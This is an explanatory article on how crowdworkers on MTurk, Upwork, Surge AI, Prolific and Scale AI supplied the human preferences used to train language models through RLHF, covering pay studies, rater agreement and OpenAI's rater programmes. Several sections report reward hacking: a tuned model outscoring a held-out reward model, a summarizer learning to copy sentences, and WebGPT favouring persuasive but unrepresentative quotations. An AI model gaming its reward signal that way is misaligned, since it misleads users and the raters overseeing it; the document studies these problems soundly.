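# Crowdwork platforms and the human feedback used to train language models: MTurk, Upwork, Surge AI and Prolific

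## How paid human choices become a training signal

Crowdwork is paid work that a client splits into tasks and gives out through an online platform, usually to independent contractors. Amazon launched the best-known crowdwork platform, Mechanical Turk (MTurk), in 2005 and permanently closed it on 30 September 2026 (Amazon, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026). In the years between, companies that build language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, began hiring people to judge their models' output. They found these raters on MTurk, on the freelance site Upwork, and through firms such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Prolific, then trained the models on the raters' choices.

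Public information only partly shows which vendors supplied which developers. Some developers name their suppliers in their own papers. Other links rest only on a vendor's claim or on press reports, which are weaker evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic both named their suppliers in early papers, which also describe in unusual detail how paid workers' choices were used to change a model.

### From a click to a changed model

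After its first training, on a vast body of text, a language model can continue text but doesn't reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model at this stage. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one part of that further training.

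The standard method comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors on Upwork and through Scale AI. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts to train its GPT-3 model to imitate those answers. The contractors also ranked model-written answers to another 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that scores any answer. In the last stage, the language model answered 31,000 prompts without human labels, and the reward model scored its answers.

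Anthropic's rating task looked simpler than OpenAI's. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a chat interface in which a worker typed a message, saw two replies, picked one, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons, each recording that the worker preferred one reply to the other. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 comparisons.

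The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer swapped for one that puts out a single number. Suppose it gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns the gap between the scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores one point more than B, the reward model predicts that A will be chosen with probability 1/(1 + e^-1), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of two points gives 88%, and a lead of three gives 95%.

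Training starts from poor scores and corrects them against the recorded choices. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to shrink, is

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{chosen answer preferred to the other})$$

When the reward model scores answer A 1 point above answer B, a rater who picks A adds a loss of 0.31 and a rater who picks B adds 1.31. The unexpected choice of B also has a larger effect on the scores, narrowing the gap with a gradient of 0.73, while the choice of A widens it with a gradient of 0.27. If 73 out of 100 raters pick A, these effects cancel and the gap stays at 1. Disagreement among raters therefore produces a small gap between the scores, which doesn't show who disagreed.

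*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that this amounts to logistic regression on score differences. It also warns against reading the formula as a claim that human values are literally a single number. Because only the differences matter, adding ten points to every score leaves each prediction the same, so OpenAI had to set the zero point by hand, at the average score of the contractors' own written answers.

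Bai and colleagues tested the predicted percentages on comparisons they had held back from training. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness data, raters' choices closely matched the predictions. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident. The researchers add that these results hold only within the range of scores they tested and for people resembling their own raters.

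Then comes the tuning. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this process drifts towards odd text that happens to score well. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an earlier OpenAI project, therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

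$$R = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})}$$

The fraction compares how likely the tuned model is to write the answer with how likely its starting version was to write it, and β sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from that version. The penalty keeps the model's answers varied and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

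The penalty has limits. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, tuned a language model against one and checked the result with the other. The two reward models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other, so fresh raters would not have noticed part of the apparent progress. In response, Anthropic gave raters updated models roughly weekly for about five weeks and retrained on their new choices.

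RLHF is now only one part of this later training. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert lists it alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. Answers written by models have largely replaced answers written by people as examples to imitate. AI feedback, in which another model makes the comparisons, does about as well as human feedback in academic tests, but leading laboratories still treat their human comparisons as a competitive asset. Bradley–Terry reward models were still in use in 2025, when *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an open collection of human comparisons, came with them and with a newer type that writes a critique before it gives a score.

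### What else raters produce

Preference comparisons train the reward model directly, while much of raters' other work affects it only indirectly or not at all.

Written demonstrations are answers that a person composes from scratch, and the language model learns to imitate them. They affect the reward model only indirectly, because OpenAI built its reward model from a copy of the model trained on demonstrations.

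Red-teaming dialogues are attempts to make a model misbehave. Anthropic's workers tried to provoke toxic language or get help with harmful tasks, such as planning a bank robbery, and at each turn they picked the more harmful of two replies. These choices trained the reward model to score the picked reply lower. Anthropic's first batch of data contained 42,000 of these comparisons and 44,000 for helpfulness. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. A developer can also keep red-teaming dialogues only as a record of failures, without training on them.

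Labels for safety filters look similar to preference labels but serve a different purpose. A person marks a single passage as violent or sexual, for example, and the developer trains a separate classifier on these labels to block or remove such text. This process doesn't use pairs of answers or a reward model. OpenAI's contractors also applied labels of this kind for InstructGPT, such as when an answer denigrated a protected class, but those labels were used to evaluate the finished models.

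These are evaluation ratings, which compare or grade models after training. Ouyang and colleagues collected them on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training, partly as scores from 1 to 7. They told contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, so they graded InstructGPT by a different standard from the one used to train it. Evaluation ratings sometimes become training data too. Anthropic's workers compared models with one another to rank them, and Anthropic added those comparisons to its training data.

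### How often raters agree

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two people, or a person and a model, make the same choice. Choosing at random between two answers would give a rate of 50%.

Reported agreement rates are well below 100%. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. At Anthropic, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of roughly 320 sampled comparisons.

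An agreement rate measures how often two raters make the same choice, while the percentage in the Bradley–Terry formula is the chance that a rater prefers A to B. If 73% of raters prefer A, two raters picked at random both choose A about 53% of the time and both choose B about 7% of the time, so they agree about 61% of the time. For two raters to agree 73% of the time, raters have to split about 84 to 16. An agreement rate in the seventies therefore means that opinion on the typical pair is fairly lopsided, with a steady minority preferring the other response.

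### Four ways to hire a rater

Developers have reached raters through four kinds of arrangement. The table gives the usual pattern for each; individual contracts differ.

| Arrangement | Who selects the worker | Who sets the pay | Who sees the worker's identity | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microtask marketplace (MTurk) | Workers pick tasks; the requester can demand qualifications | The requester, per task | The platform; to the requester the worker is mostly anonymous | The requester, by rejecting work or posting no more; the worker, by taking no more |
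| Freelance marketplace (Upwork) | The client picks a named person | Client and freelancer agree a rate, often hourly | The client and the platform | Either side |
| Managed vendor (Surge AI, Scale AI) | The vendor recruits and tests | The vendor, out of the client's fee | The vendor; the client only if the vendor shares it | The vendor can drop a rater; the client can end the project |
| Research panel (Prolific) | The client filters by recorded traits; matching members sign up | The client, above a floor set by the platform | The platform; the client sees traits, usually not names | The participant, by withdrawing; the client, by closing the study |

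MTurk called its clients requesters. Amazon described the platform as a marketplace where workers found and accepted tasks. Under its *Participation Agreement*, Amazon was only a venue that screened nobody, had no control over pay and took no part in disputes. Requesters could reject work "for good cause", which cancelled the payment. *Taking A HIT* (2016), a study of the platform, described each transaction as mostly anonymous. MTurk also had no minimum hourly rate, and Terms.Law, a secondary source, contrasts it with Prolific on this point.

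These categories overlap in real projects, so knowing the platform isn't enough to tell who controlled the work. OpenAI found some of its contractors through a vendor but ran its own screening and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Anthropic hired on an anonymous marketplace and then invited its preferred workers to a Slack channel.

### Where someone's judgement enters

A rater's choice is one of many decisions that shape the training signal, and other people make most of the rest. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation for six model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Developers described the format of their comparisons fairly openly but disclosed much less about how they chose and trained raters, picked prompts or filtered the results.

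Developers choose the prompts first, because workers can only state preferences about the prompts they are shown. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from people trying out OpenAI's models on its website. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted users from a waitlist that began with its own employees. More than 96% of the data was in English.

The instructions given to workers also shape the training signal. OpenAI told its contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions, such as what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. Anthropic mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. This choice gives more weight to the views of whoever the company recruits.

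Recruitment and screening determine whose choices are used. OpenAI tested how well applicants spotted sensitive content and how often they agreed with its researchers, so applicants who disagreed with the researchers were less likely to be hired. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters to agree with researchers and kept monitoring whether they did, so the 77% agreement they report is partly a product of their own procedure. Anthropic spot-checked workers' writing and did not select them for agreement, which may explain some of its lower figure, though the tasks also differed. Screening doesn't seem to be what makes raters agree with each other. A separate group that OpenAI hired from the same suppliers without any test agreed among themselves 77.3% of the time, more than the screened group did.

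A rater has to guess what an unseen user wanted and decide how much checking to do for the pay. Anthropic told its workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to verify much. The workers often preferred answers with broken web links.

After workers choose between answers, the developer filters their choices. Anthropic's interface recorded how strongly a worker preferred an answer, and the company discarded the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. On MTurk, filtering could also affect a worker's pay. Silberman and Irani (2016), in *Operating an employer reputation system*, describe software that gave the same task to several workers, paid those who gave the majority answer, and treated any other answer as wrong and did not pay for it.

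For InstructGPT, OpenAI saved money by having a single contractor label most comparisons, so there was usually no second opinion to record and no vote to take. Training the reward model then averaged the contractors' preferences by fitting one set of scores to the choices of about 40 people.

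## Mechanical Turk and the rules of online piecework, 2005 to 2018

Amazon marketed MTurk to programmers alongside rented computing power and storage. Jeff Bezos introduced it to an audience at MIT in 2006 as "human-as-a-service". A requester could use software to send out thousands of tasks and collect the answers without having to deal with the people who did them. Irani and Silberman (2013) argue in *Turkopticon* that the platform depended on keeping workers out of sight, which let employers think of themselves as builders of technology and not worry about working conditions.

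### From posting to payment

To post work, a requester built a web form, wrote instructions, set a price for each task and chose which workers could take it. Requesters could filter workers by country, skill test or approval rating, the share of a worker's past tasks that requesters had approved and paid for. A worker who accepted a task could submit it or return it unfinished for no pay. Amazon gave requesters 30 days to judge submitted work and charged them a fee on top of the worker's reward.

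Amazon's participation agreement gave requesters full rights over every submission, including work they rejected and didn't pay for, so workers had no legal recourse when a requester rejected their answers and then used them. Some requesters abused this, according to Academe Blog's *Academia and the Ethics of Crowdsourced Research* (2021), and others rejected good work because of technical problems.

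Workers could write to object, but requesters didn't have to reply. Dahn Tamir, a large-scale requester, told Irani that the time spent looking at a worker's email "costs more than what you paid them". The head of a crowdsourcing startup told her that his team used complaints to judge how well its checking software worked. If many workers complained about a task, the team looked into changing the software but rarely reversed earlier rejections.

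A rejection also lowered the worker's approval rating. If a requester accepted only workers rated above 95%, a worker with five rejections in their first hundred tasks would be excluded, and so would a newcomer with one rejection in twenty tasks.

Amazon also awarded a "Masters" qualification to workers with strong records, and requesters could restrict tasks to them. *Tactical Patterns for Grassroots Urban Repair* (2020) did this after early trials in which workers without the qualification left a jumble of objects on the screen. The researchers couldn't tell whether their tool was at fault or the workers weren't trying. They expected Masters workers to take more care because Amazon kept the qualification under review. One participant told them by email that rejections were "very serious", and the researchers add that this applied especially to people trying to keep the qualification. Anthropic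 later recruited Masters workers too.

### What an hour of work paid

Amazon defined MTurk workers as independent contractors, who have no right to a minimum wage. Irani and Silberman pointed out that no court had tested this classification and that US courts had rejected a similar one in the 1985 case *Donovan v. DialAmerica*. The courts in that case ruled that home workers paid a fixed price for each telephone number they looked up were employees entitled to the minimum wage. Researchers often compare MTurk pay with the US federal minimum of $7.25 an hour.

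The comparison requires knowing how long people worked. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) calculated hourly pay using logs from a browser plugin that workers had installed. Between September 2014 and January 2017, the plugin logged 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers, recording each task's price and the times when the worker accepted it and submitted or returned it. For each worker, the researchers divided total pay by total time on tasks, including time spent on returned tasks, which paid nothing.

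The median worker earned $1.77 an hour. Only 111 workers, about 4%, averaged more than $7.25, and half of those had done 12 tasks or fewer.

This calculation counted some minutes more than once, because workers often accepted several tasks at a time so that nobody else could take them, and the clock ran on all of them. When Hara and colleagues merged overlapping tasks so that each minute counted once, the median rose to $2.11. The calculation also left out the time between tasks, when workers were searching or waiting for a page to load. Adding gaps of up to one minute lowered the median to $1.99, though this still left out longer searches.

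Returned tasks took up 45,778 of the 143,981 logged hours, far more unpaid time than searching or rejection. The short gaps between tasks took up about 4,600 hours. The plugin captured the requester's decision for fewer than a third of tasks, and requesters had rejected only 0.6% of those. Hara and colleagues suspect that workers kept this figure low by returning tasks they thought a requester might reject. If so, some of the time lost to returned tasks was due to the risk of rejection.

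The 45,778 hours probably overstate the effort workers lost on returned tasks. Hara and colleagues dropped the longest and shortest 5% of submitted tasks, partly to exclude workers who had stepped away, but kept every returned task. Half of the returned tasks lasted less than 30 seconds, but the average was over six minutes, so a minority of very long tasks make up most of the total. The logs don't show whether those workers were struggling with a broken form or had left a browser tab open.

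In 2023, eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to the heads of Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies about the treatment of data workers. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *AI's Somewhat Hidden Secret*, the letter cited an estimated median wage of $1.77 an hour on MTurk, the same as the lowest per-worker median that Hara and colleagues found. The logs in that study mainly cover late 2015 to late 2016, before ChatGPT or Claude existed, and include every kind of task, so the figure is poor evidence of what those models' raters earned.

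### Why other researchers found more than $5

Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Is it ethical to use Mechanical Turk for behavioral research?*, called the $2 estimate an outlier. They used records of more than 26 million completed tasks from CloudResearch, a company that helps researchers run studies on MTurk. Mean pay rose from $5.48 an hour in late 2015 to $6.85 by the end of 2019. All five researchers work for CloudResearch and declare this as a potential competing interest.

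Hara and colleagues' own data give a similar answer when averaged in the same way.

| Estimate | Averaged over | Returned tasks | Gaps between tasks | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hara and colleagues, median | Workers | Included at $0 | Left out | 1.77 |
| Hara and colleagues, median, overlaps merged | Workers | Included at $0 | Up to one minute | 1.99 |
| Hara and colleagues, mean | Workers | Included at $0 | Left out | 3.13 |
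| Hara and colleagues, mean | Tasks | Included at $0 | Left out | 5.66 |
| Hara and colleagues, mean | Tasks | Left out | Left out | 6.53 |
| Moss and colleagues, mean | Tasks | Left out | Left out | 5.48 (2015) to 6.85 (2019) |

The largest increase comes from averaging over tasks instead of workers. Leaving out returned tasks then adds less than a dollar, because a returned task counts as one task no matter how long it took.

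Moss and colleagues defend the mean with the example of a worker who does nine tasks for $1 each and one for $20. The median is $1 per task, which leaves out most of the money. This is a fair objection to a median over tasks, but the $1.77 figure is a median over workers, and each worker's rate already includes everything that worker earned.

Averaging hourly rates over tasks has a different problem because it ignores how long each task lasted. Suppose a worker spends one minute on a task that pays 20 cents and the other 59 minutes of the hour on a task that pays $1. The hourly rates are $12 and about $1.02, which average $6.51, but the worker earned $1.20 in that hour.

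Dividing total pay by total time avoids this. The workers studied by Hara and colleagues earned an average of $95.96 each, or about $256,000 together, which comes to $1.78 per logged hour. The rate rises to about $2.60 if time spent on returned tasks is excluded, or if returned tasks stay in but overlapping minutes are counted only once. Unpaid time and double counting can therefore explain a difference of around 80 cents an hour in this dataset, but not the gap between these rates and $6.

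Pay also varied with the kind of work. CloudResearch's records come from researchers' studies, while Hara and colleagues logged whatever tasks the plugin's users did. Their logs included more than 300,000 data-transcription tasks, which paid a median of $1.24 an hour, compared with $4.88 for surveys. Tasks that involved rating or interpreting, the closest match to comparing chatbot answers, had the highest median at $8.94, although most of these were video evaluations.

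Hara and colleagues also report that the average requester paid $11.58 an hour. This average counts every requester equally, whether they posted one task or 405,709.

### Who did the work

Researchers disagreed about how many people depended on this money. Williamson (2016), in *On the Ethics of Crowdsourced Research*, wrote that many participants worked long hours on surveys for very low wages to meet their basic needs. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri raised a similar concern in *Ghost Work* (2019). Moss and colleagues objected that most such accounts relied on anecdotes or small, often self-selected groups. They surveyed 4,094 US workers in two random samples, balanced by how many tasks people had completed.

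In the first survey, 56% of workers called MTurk paid leisure, 37% part-time work and 7.5% full-time work. About 20% used the money for essential living expenses, and 65% felt underpaid. A small group of very active workers did most of the tasks, but people with more than 5,000 completed tasks made up only 11% of the sample. Moss and colleagues say their main findings held when they weighted the answers by how much work each person did. Even among the most experienced workers, fewer than 20% described MTurk as full-time work.

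*Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis, 2018) reports the results of a 30-second survey posted on MTurk every 15 minutes from March 2015 to July 2017. The survey paid five cents, and 39,461 different workers answered it. About 75% were in the United States and 16% in India, though Indian workers are overrepresented in these raw figures because they were more likely to take the survey. Women made up 51% of workers overall and 55% of those in the US. 60% of workers were born after 1980, compared with 40% of working-age Americans. The median household income of US workers on MTurk was about $47,000, $10,000 below the national median.

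The mix of workers' countries changed over the years. *Who Are the Crowdworkers?* (Ross, Irani and colleagues, 2010) described a shift from mostly moderate-income Americans towards a more international workforce with many young, well-educated Indians. Using data from the same ongoing survey as Difallah and colleagues, Pew Research Center found that about 80% of respondents were in the US in early 2016. That share fell sharply in May, probably because Amazon had relaxed its 2012 limits on foreign sign-ups.

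The share of workers in the US also varied over the day, from about 90% at midnight UTC to about 45% at 10 a.m. UTC. A requester who posted a batch early in the American morning could unintentionally get a very different group of workers.

Difallah and colleagues estimated that MTurk had more than 100,000 workers, with about 2,000 active at any moment. Half of any group of workers left within 12 to 18 months, and newcomers replaced them. The estimate builds on a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one survey reaches n₁ workers, a later one reaches n₂, and m workers answer both, the simplest estimate of the population is

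$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Two surveys of 1,000 workers with 100 people in common would therefore suggest a population of 10,000. The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to take part. On MTurk, some workers took part far more often than others, so the surveys overlapped more and the population looked smaller than it was. An earlier study had put the population at about 7,300. Difallah and colleagues allowed for differences in how often workers took part.

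Uneven participation also affected requesters. Tasks went to whoever took them first, so the most active workers supplied a large share of the answers. A requester with 100,000 people available could still collect judgements mainly from a small minority of them.

### Turkopticon

Irani and Silberman posted a task on MTurk that asked workers what a "Workers' Bill of Rights" should contain. Of the 67 people who answered, 35 said that requesters regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily. Twenty-six wanted faster payment, and only seven mentioned a minimum wage or a minimum payment per task.

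These answers became the basis for Turkopticon, a browser extension and website where workers reviewed requesters and checked their reputations before accepting a task. It came out in February 2009, according to Communications of the ACM. MTurk already showed requesters how often others had approved a worker's submissions, but it gave workers no similar record of requesters.

The reviews helped workers find the better-paying requesters, who were a minority and mostly posted few tasks. In Hara and colleagues' logs, 4,473 of 16,721 requesters paid more than the federal minimum wage, and only 962 of those had posted more than ten tasks.

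By September 2013, 21,160 people had registered on Turkopticon's website, according to a document published by IG Metall, the German metalworkers' union. The site's creators had hoped it might prompt Amazon to add a rating system for requesters to MTurk. Amazon didn't, and its executives said "the community handles the problems". Turkopticon could warn workers about a requester, but it couldn't reverse a rejection or recover lost pay.

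Turkopticon later became a worker-run advocacy organization. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, describes organizing with it from 2020. Its members helped workers with mass rejections and account suspensions, including bans on people who shared an internet address with a family member. They also met Amazon's MTurk teams to propose changes. Kauffman, who started on MTurk in 2015 after an illness required working from home, disputes the claim that workers in this position simply chose low pay.

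### What Prolific and Upwork changed

Prolific, founded in 2014 as a panel for academic studies, took over some of the decisions that MTurk left to requesters. UCLA Anderson Review, which summarizes a 2024 study of crowdworkers, reports that Prolific vetted people before admitting them and tried to match their number to the available work. It required clients to pay at least $8 an hour and directed more studies to participants who had done fewer, which reduced the time they spent searching. A participant who takes longer than expected on a study with a fixed payment can still earn less than the hourly minimum.

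Prolific records participants' traits in advance, so researchers don't have to screen people first. On MTurk, requesters often screened workers with unpaid qualification tasks. Hara and colleagues logged 23,268 tasks with no reward, typically profile surveys and other qualification tasks.

In the 2024 study, 165 respondents had worked on both platforms, and Prolific got a significantly higher fairness rating than any other platform. The researchers sought people active on several platforms, so the sample wasn't representative. Prolific also used the ethical case against MTurk to promote itself, publishing a 2019 blog post called *Stop using MTurk for research*. Moss and colleagues cite the post as an example of the criticism they wanted to test.

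Under Upwork's hourly contracts, the client pays for slow or wasted work, including time spent reading instructions or dealing with a broken form. On MTurk, a worker who gave up on a broken form wasn't paid for that time. Upwork freelancers still aren't paid for finding and applying for contracts, but they do this once per contract instead of once per task.

Under an hourly contract, the client also doesn't pay separately for each answer. A client who dislikes a judgement can discuss it with the freelancer or end the contract, but has no fee for that answer to withhold, unlike clients using the majority-vote software that Silberman and Irani describe.

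## OpenAI's hired raters, from Scale AI to InstructGPT, 2019 to 2022

In 2019 OpenAI bought judgements of its language models much as requesters bought work on MTurk, with little contact between its researchers and the raters. Over the next three years the company did more of the raters' training and supervision itself. OpenAI's papers name the suppliers for all four projects described here.

### A summarizer that copied

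In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, to continue stories in a cheerful or descriptive style and to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Their software sent Scale AI a text with four model-written options, and Scale returned the rater's choice. OpenAI explained each task to Scale with a short list of instructions and up to about 100 comparisons that the researchers had labelled themselves. In the instructions for summaries, OpenAI asked raters to look for accuracy and usefulness and to mark down information that wasn't in the text, but didn't mention copying.

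Scale handled quality control. A few trusted raters labelled a large set of items, and Scale kept the ones on which several of them agreed. It mixed these test items into its freelancers' real tasks and removed people who did badly on them. The test items came from the original GPT-2, so they looked less like the real tasks as training changed the model's writing.

OpenAI also wanted the choices quickly. It collected them during training and retrained the reward model 19 times, so that the reward model could keep up with the changing language model. By the time Scale spotted a poor rater, OpenAI might already have used that person's choices.

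After training on 60,000 choices, the summarizer mostly copied whole sentences, doing so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Raters preferred its output to human-written summaries for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles. They slightly preferred the even cruder method of taking the first three sentences of the text.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. Before this training, GPT-2 sometimes copied a sentence and sometimes wrote its own. Copied sentences were usually true, but the researchers judged only 6 of its 30 summaries on each dataset accurate. Even if no rater cut corners, raters who followed the instructions would tend to pick copies, the reward model would score copying highly, and reinforcement learning would produce more of it. After training, the model was accurate on 26 of 30 Reddit posts and 29 of 30 articles.

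That doesn't explain why raters also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. The researchers suspect that some raters mainly checked whether a summary's sentences appeared in the text, which is much faster than judging whether the summary covers the main points. Such a rater would pass over a good paraphrase, so training would again reward copying. The researchers didn't measure how many raters did this.

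OpenAI's next summarization project provides some evidence about this suspicion. Stiennon and colleagues found that their raters also preferred the first three sentences of news articles to the human-written summaries, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked. The 2019 raters may therefore have been right about the news articles. On Reddit posts, however, copying the first three sentences did poorly with the new raters, whereas the 2019 raters had preferred it to the human-written summary 97% of the time. This makes careless rating more plausible for Reddit, although the second team had filtered the posts for quality, which may have made the human-written summaries harder to beat.

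Agreement rates were also low. Random choice among four options would give 25% agreement, and two researchers picked the same option about 60% of the time. The main text puts agreement between researchers and Scale's raters at 38% for cheerful stories and 46% for Reddit summaries, but the appendix gives 44% and 38%. The main-text figures match the appendix's rates for agreement between two raters, so they were probably copied from the wrong row. In both versions, raters agreed with the researchers much less than the researchers agreed with each other.

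The distance between the researchers and the raters also kept the researchers from noticing a coding error during the story project. The error reversed the sign of the reward. Because the instructions told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, the model learned to write it, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested letting any rater halt a training run, as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop the production line.

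### Raters trained by OpenAI

For the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues responded to these problems by collecting choices in large batches between rounds of training, which left time to check the choices, and by working closely with the raters. OpenAI still found raters through Upwork, Scale AI and another labelling service, Lionbridge, but it trained, supervised and dismissed them itself.

OpenAI's researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They hired a few raters, talked through disagreements with them, and then wrote instructions for a larger group. New raters went through paid training, in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It paid by the hour, so raters couldn't earn more per hour by rushing.

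OpenAI also built its own labelling website instead of using one like MTurk. Before seeing the Reddit post, a rater had to write down what each summary seemed to mean. The researchers found that this exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would miss. It probably also made the suspected shortcut of 2019 harder, because raters had to work out what each summary meant before they could match it against the post. The rater then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was.

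Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so OpenAI could see which raters disagreed with each other and show them those cases. The researchers answered raters' questions in a chat room, held office hours and sometimes made video calls to individual raters to discuss disagreements. They fired the lowest performers. Collecting the training set took thousands of hours of raters' time, and OpenAI released 64,832 comparisons.

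The project's headline figure, that raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, covers only summaries from one model, chosen because the researchers had labelled more of its summaries than any other model's. The estimate across all the training data is 73%. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. These rates aren't directly comparable with those from 2019, because raters now chose between two options instead of four. Unlike in 2019, raters agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

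Researchers who had discussed the comparisons with one another agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion could therefore resolve much of the disagreement, for example by giving people a common way to weigh brevity against completeness. A high agreement rate may mean only that a team has learned a shared rule, which outsiders might not choose.

OpenAI mostly didn't use other methods of getting cleaner data. Taking the most common answer from three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually paid for one answer per pair so that it could cover more pairs. Leaving out raters with poor agreement didn't make the reward model more accurate.

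The new reward model was biased towards longer summaries. The researchers asked raters to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether other people preferred the edited version and whether the reward model scored it higher. When the edit shortened a summary, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Raters preferred the resulting summarizer's work to the human-written summaries, and still did about 65% of the time after the researchers adjusted for length.

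Twenty-one raters answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Stiennon and colleagues describe the group as more likely to be White and American, though only 43% were White and 45% American. Filipinos were the next largest nationality, at 30%. The researchers thought their own judgement was an acceptable standard for summaries. They wrote that for tasks where people might disagree about what a model should do, OpenAI should hire raters from the groups the model affects and let them help define good behaviour.

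### WebGPT and answers raters could check

Raters can judge a summary from the original text alone, but they may lack the knowledge to judge an answer to an open question. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) addressed this with a model of the same name, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web and had to quote passages in support of its answers. Raters could then judge whether the quotations supported the answer, without researching the subject themselves. Nakano and colleagues argue that this makes judgements more accurate and improves agreement between raters.

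People first showed the model how to browse by answering around 6,000 questions through a simplified browser. Raters then made around 21,500 comparisons between answers. Nearly all the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

OpenAI found these contractors through Upwork and the managed vendor Surge AI. The acknowledgements list ten people from Upwork and 25 from Surge AI after the word "including", so at least 35 people contributed. Nakano and colleagues also thank four Surge AI staff members for helping to collect the data.

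The team worried that its detailed instructions had taught raters a standard that ordinary users might not share, so it hired new contractors and gave them minimal instructions. These contractors compared WebGPT's answers, with the references removed, with the most popular answers on Reddit and preferred WebGPT's 69% of the time. Contractors with the full instructions preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

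The researchers nevertheless trusted the 56% result more, partly because minimal instructions leave it unclear what people are judging. Detailed instructions make raters' choices more consistent and easier to interpret, but they also replace some of the raters' own idea of a good answer with the developer's.

References also created a new problem, because training rewarded the model for quotations that raters found convincing, even if they didn't fairly represent the evidence. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this when the model accepted the assumptions built into a question. They also found that raters struggled to spot subtle fabrications.

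### The 40 people behind InstructGPT

InstructGPT had to handle whatever OpenAI's customers typed, including sensitive and controversial requests. Agreement with researchers about summaries was no longer enough to qualify someone for the work. Ouyang and colleagues wanted raters who could recognize harmful text and who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. They judged candidates from Upwork and Scale AI on four things:

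- how often they agreed with the researchers about whether a text was sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings;
- how often they agreed with the researchers when ranking several answers by quality;
- how well they answered a small set of delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7;
- which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about.

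The team aimed for 75% agreement on each of the first two tests and a grade of 6 on the third. It treated these as soft limits and made the final choice subjectively, using anonymized results. The ranking test may have been hard to pass, because OpenAI's own researchers had agreed with one another only 73% of the time on the summarization project, though the tasks were different.

OpenAI used the fourth criterion as a substitute for hiring contractors by demographic group, which it said it couldn't legally do. It asked candidates which groups they understood. A non-Muslim candidate who claimed to recognize speech offensive to Muslims, for instance, could help to cover that group. This fell short of the proposal a year and a half earlier to hire people from affected groups, and it relied on candidates' self-assessments.

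Six of the names in the 2020 project's acknowledgements appear again in InstructGPT's, so several raters already knew OpenAI's methods. Workers in Kenya did the separate job of labelling toxic text for OpenAI's safety filter.

InstructGPT's raters did less original writing than the total of roughly 13,000 demonstrations suggests. They wrote the prompts for 11,295 of the demonstrations, but many of these prompts contained an instruction with several worked examples, and OpenAI made multiple training items from one instruction by swapping the examples. The answers to raters' own prompts were also short, and half had 18 tokens (word fragments) or fewer, which is about a dozen words.

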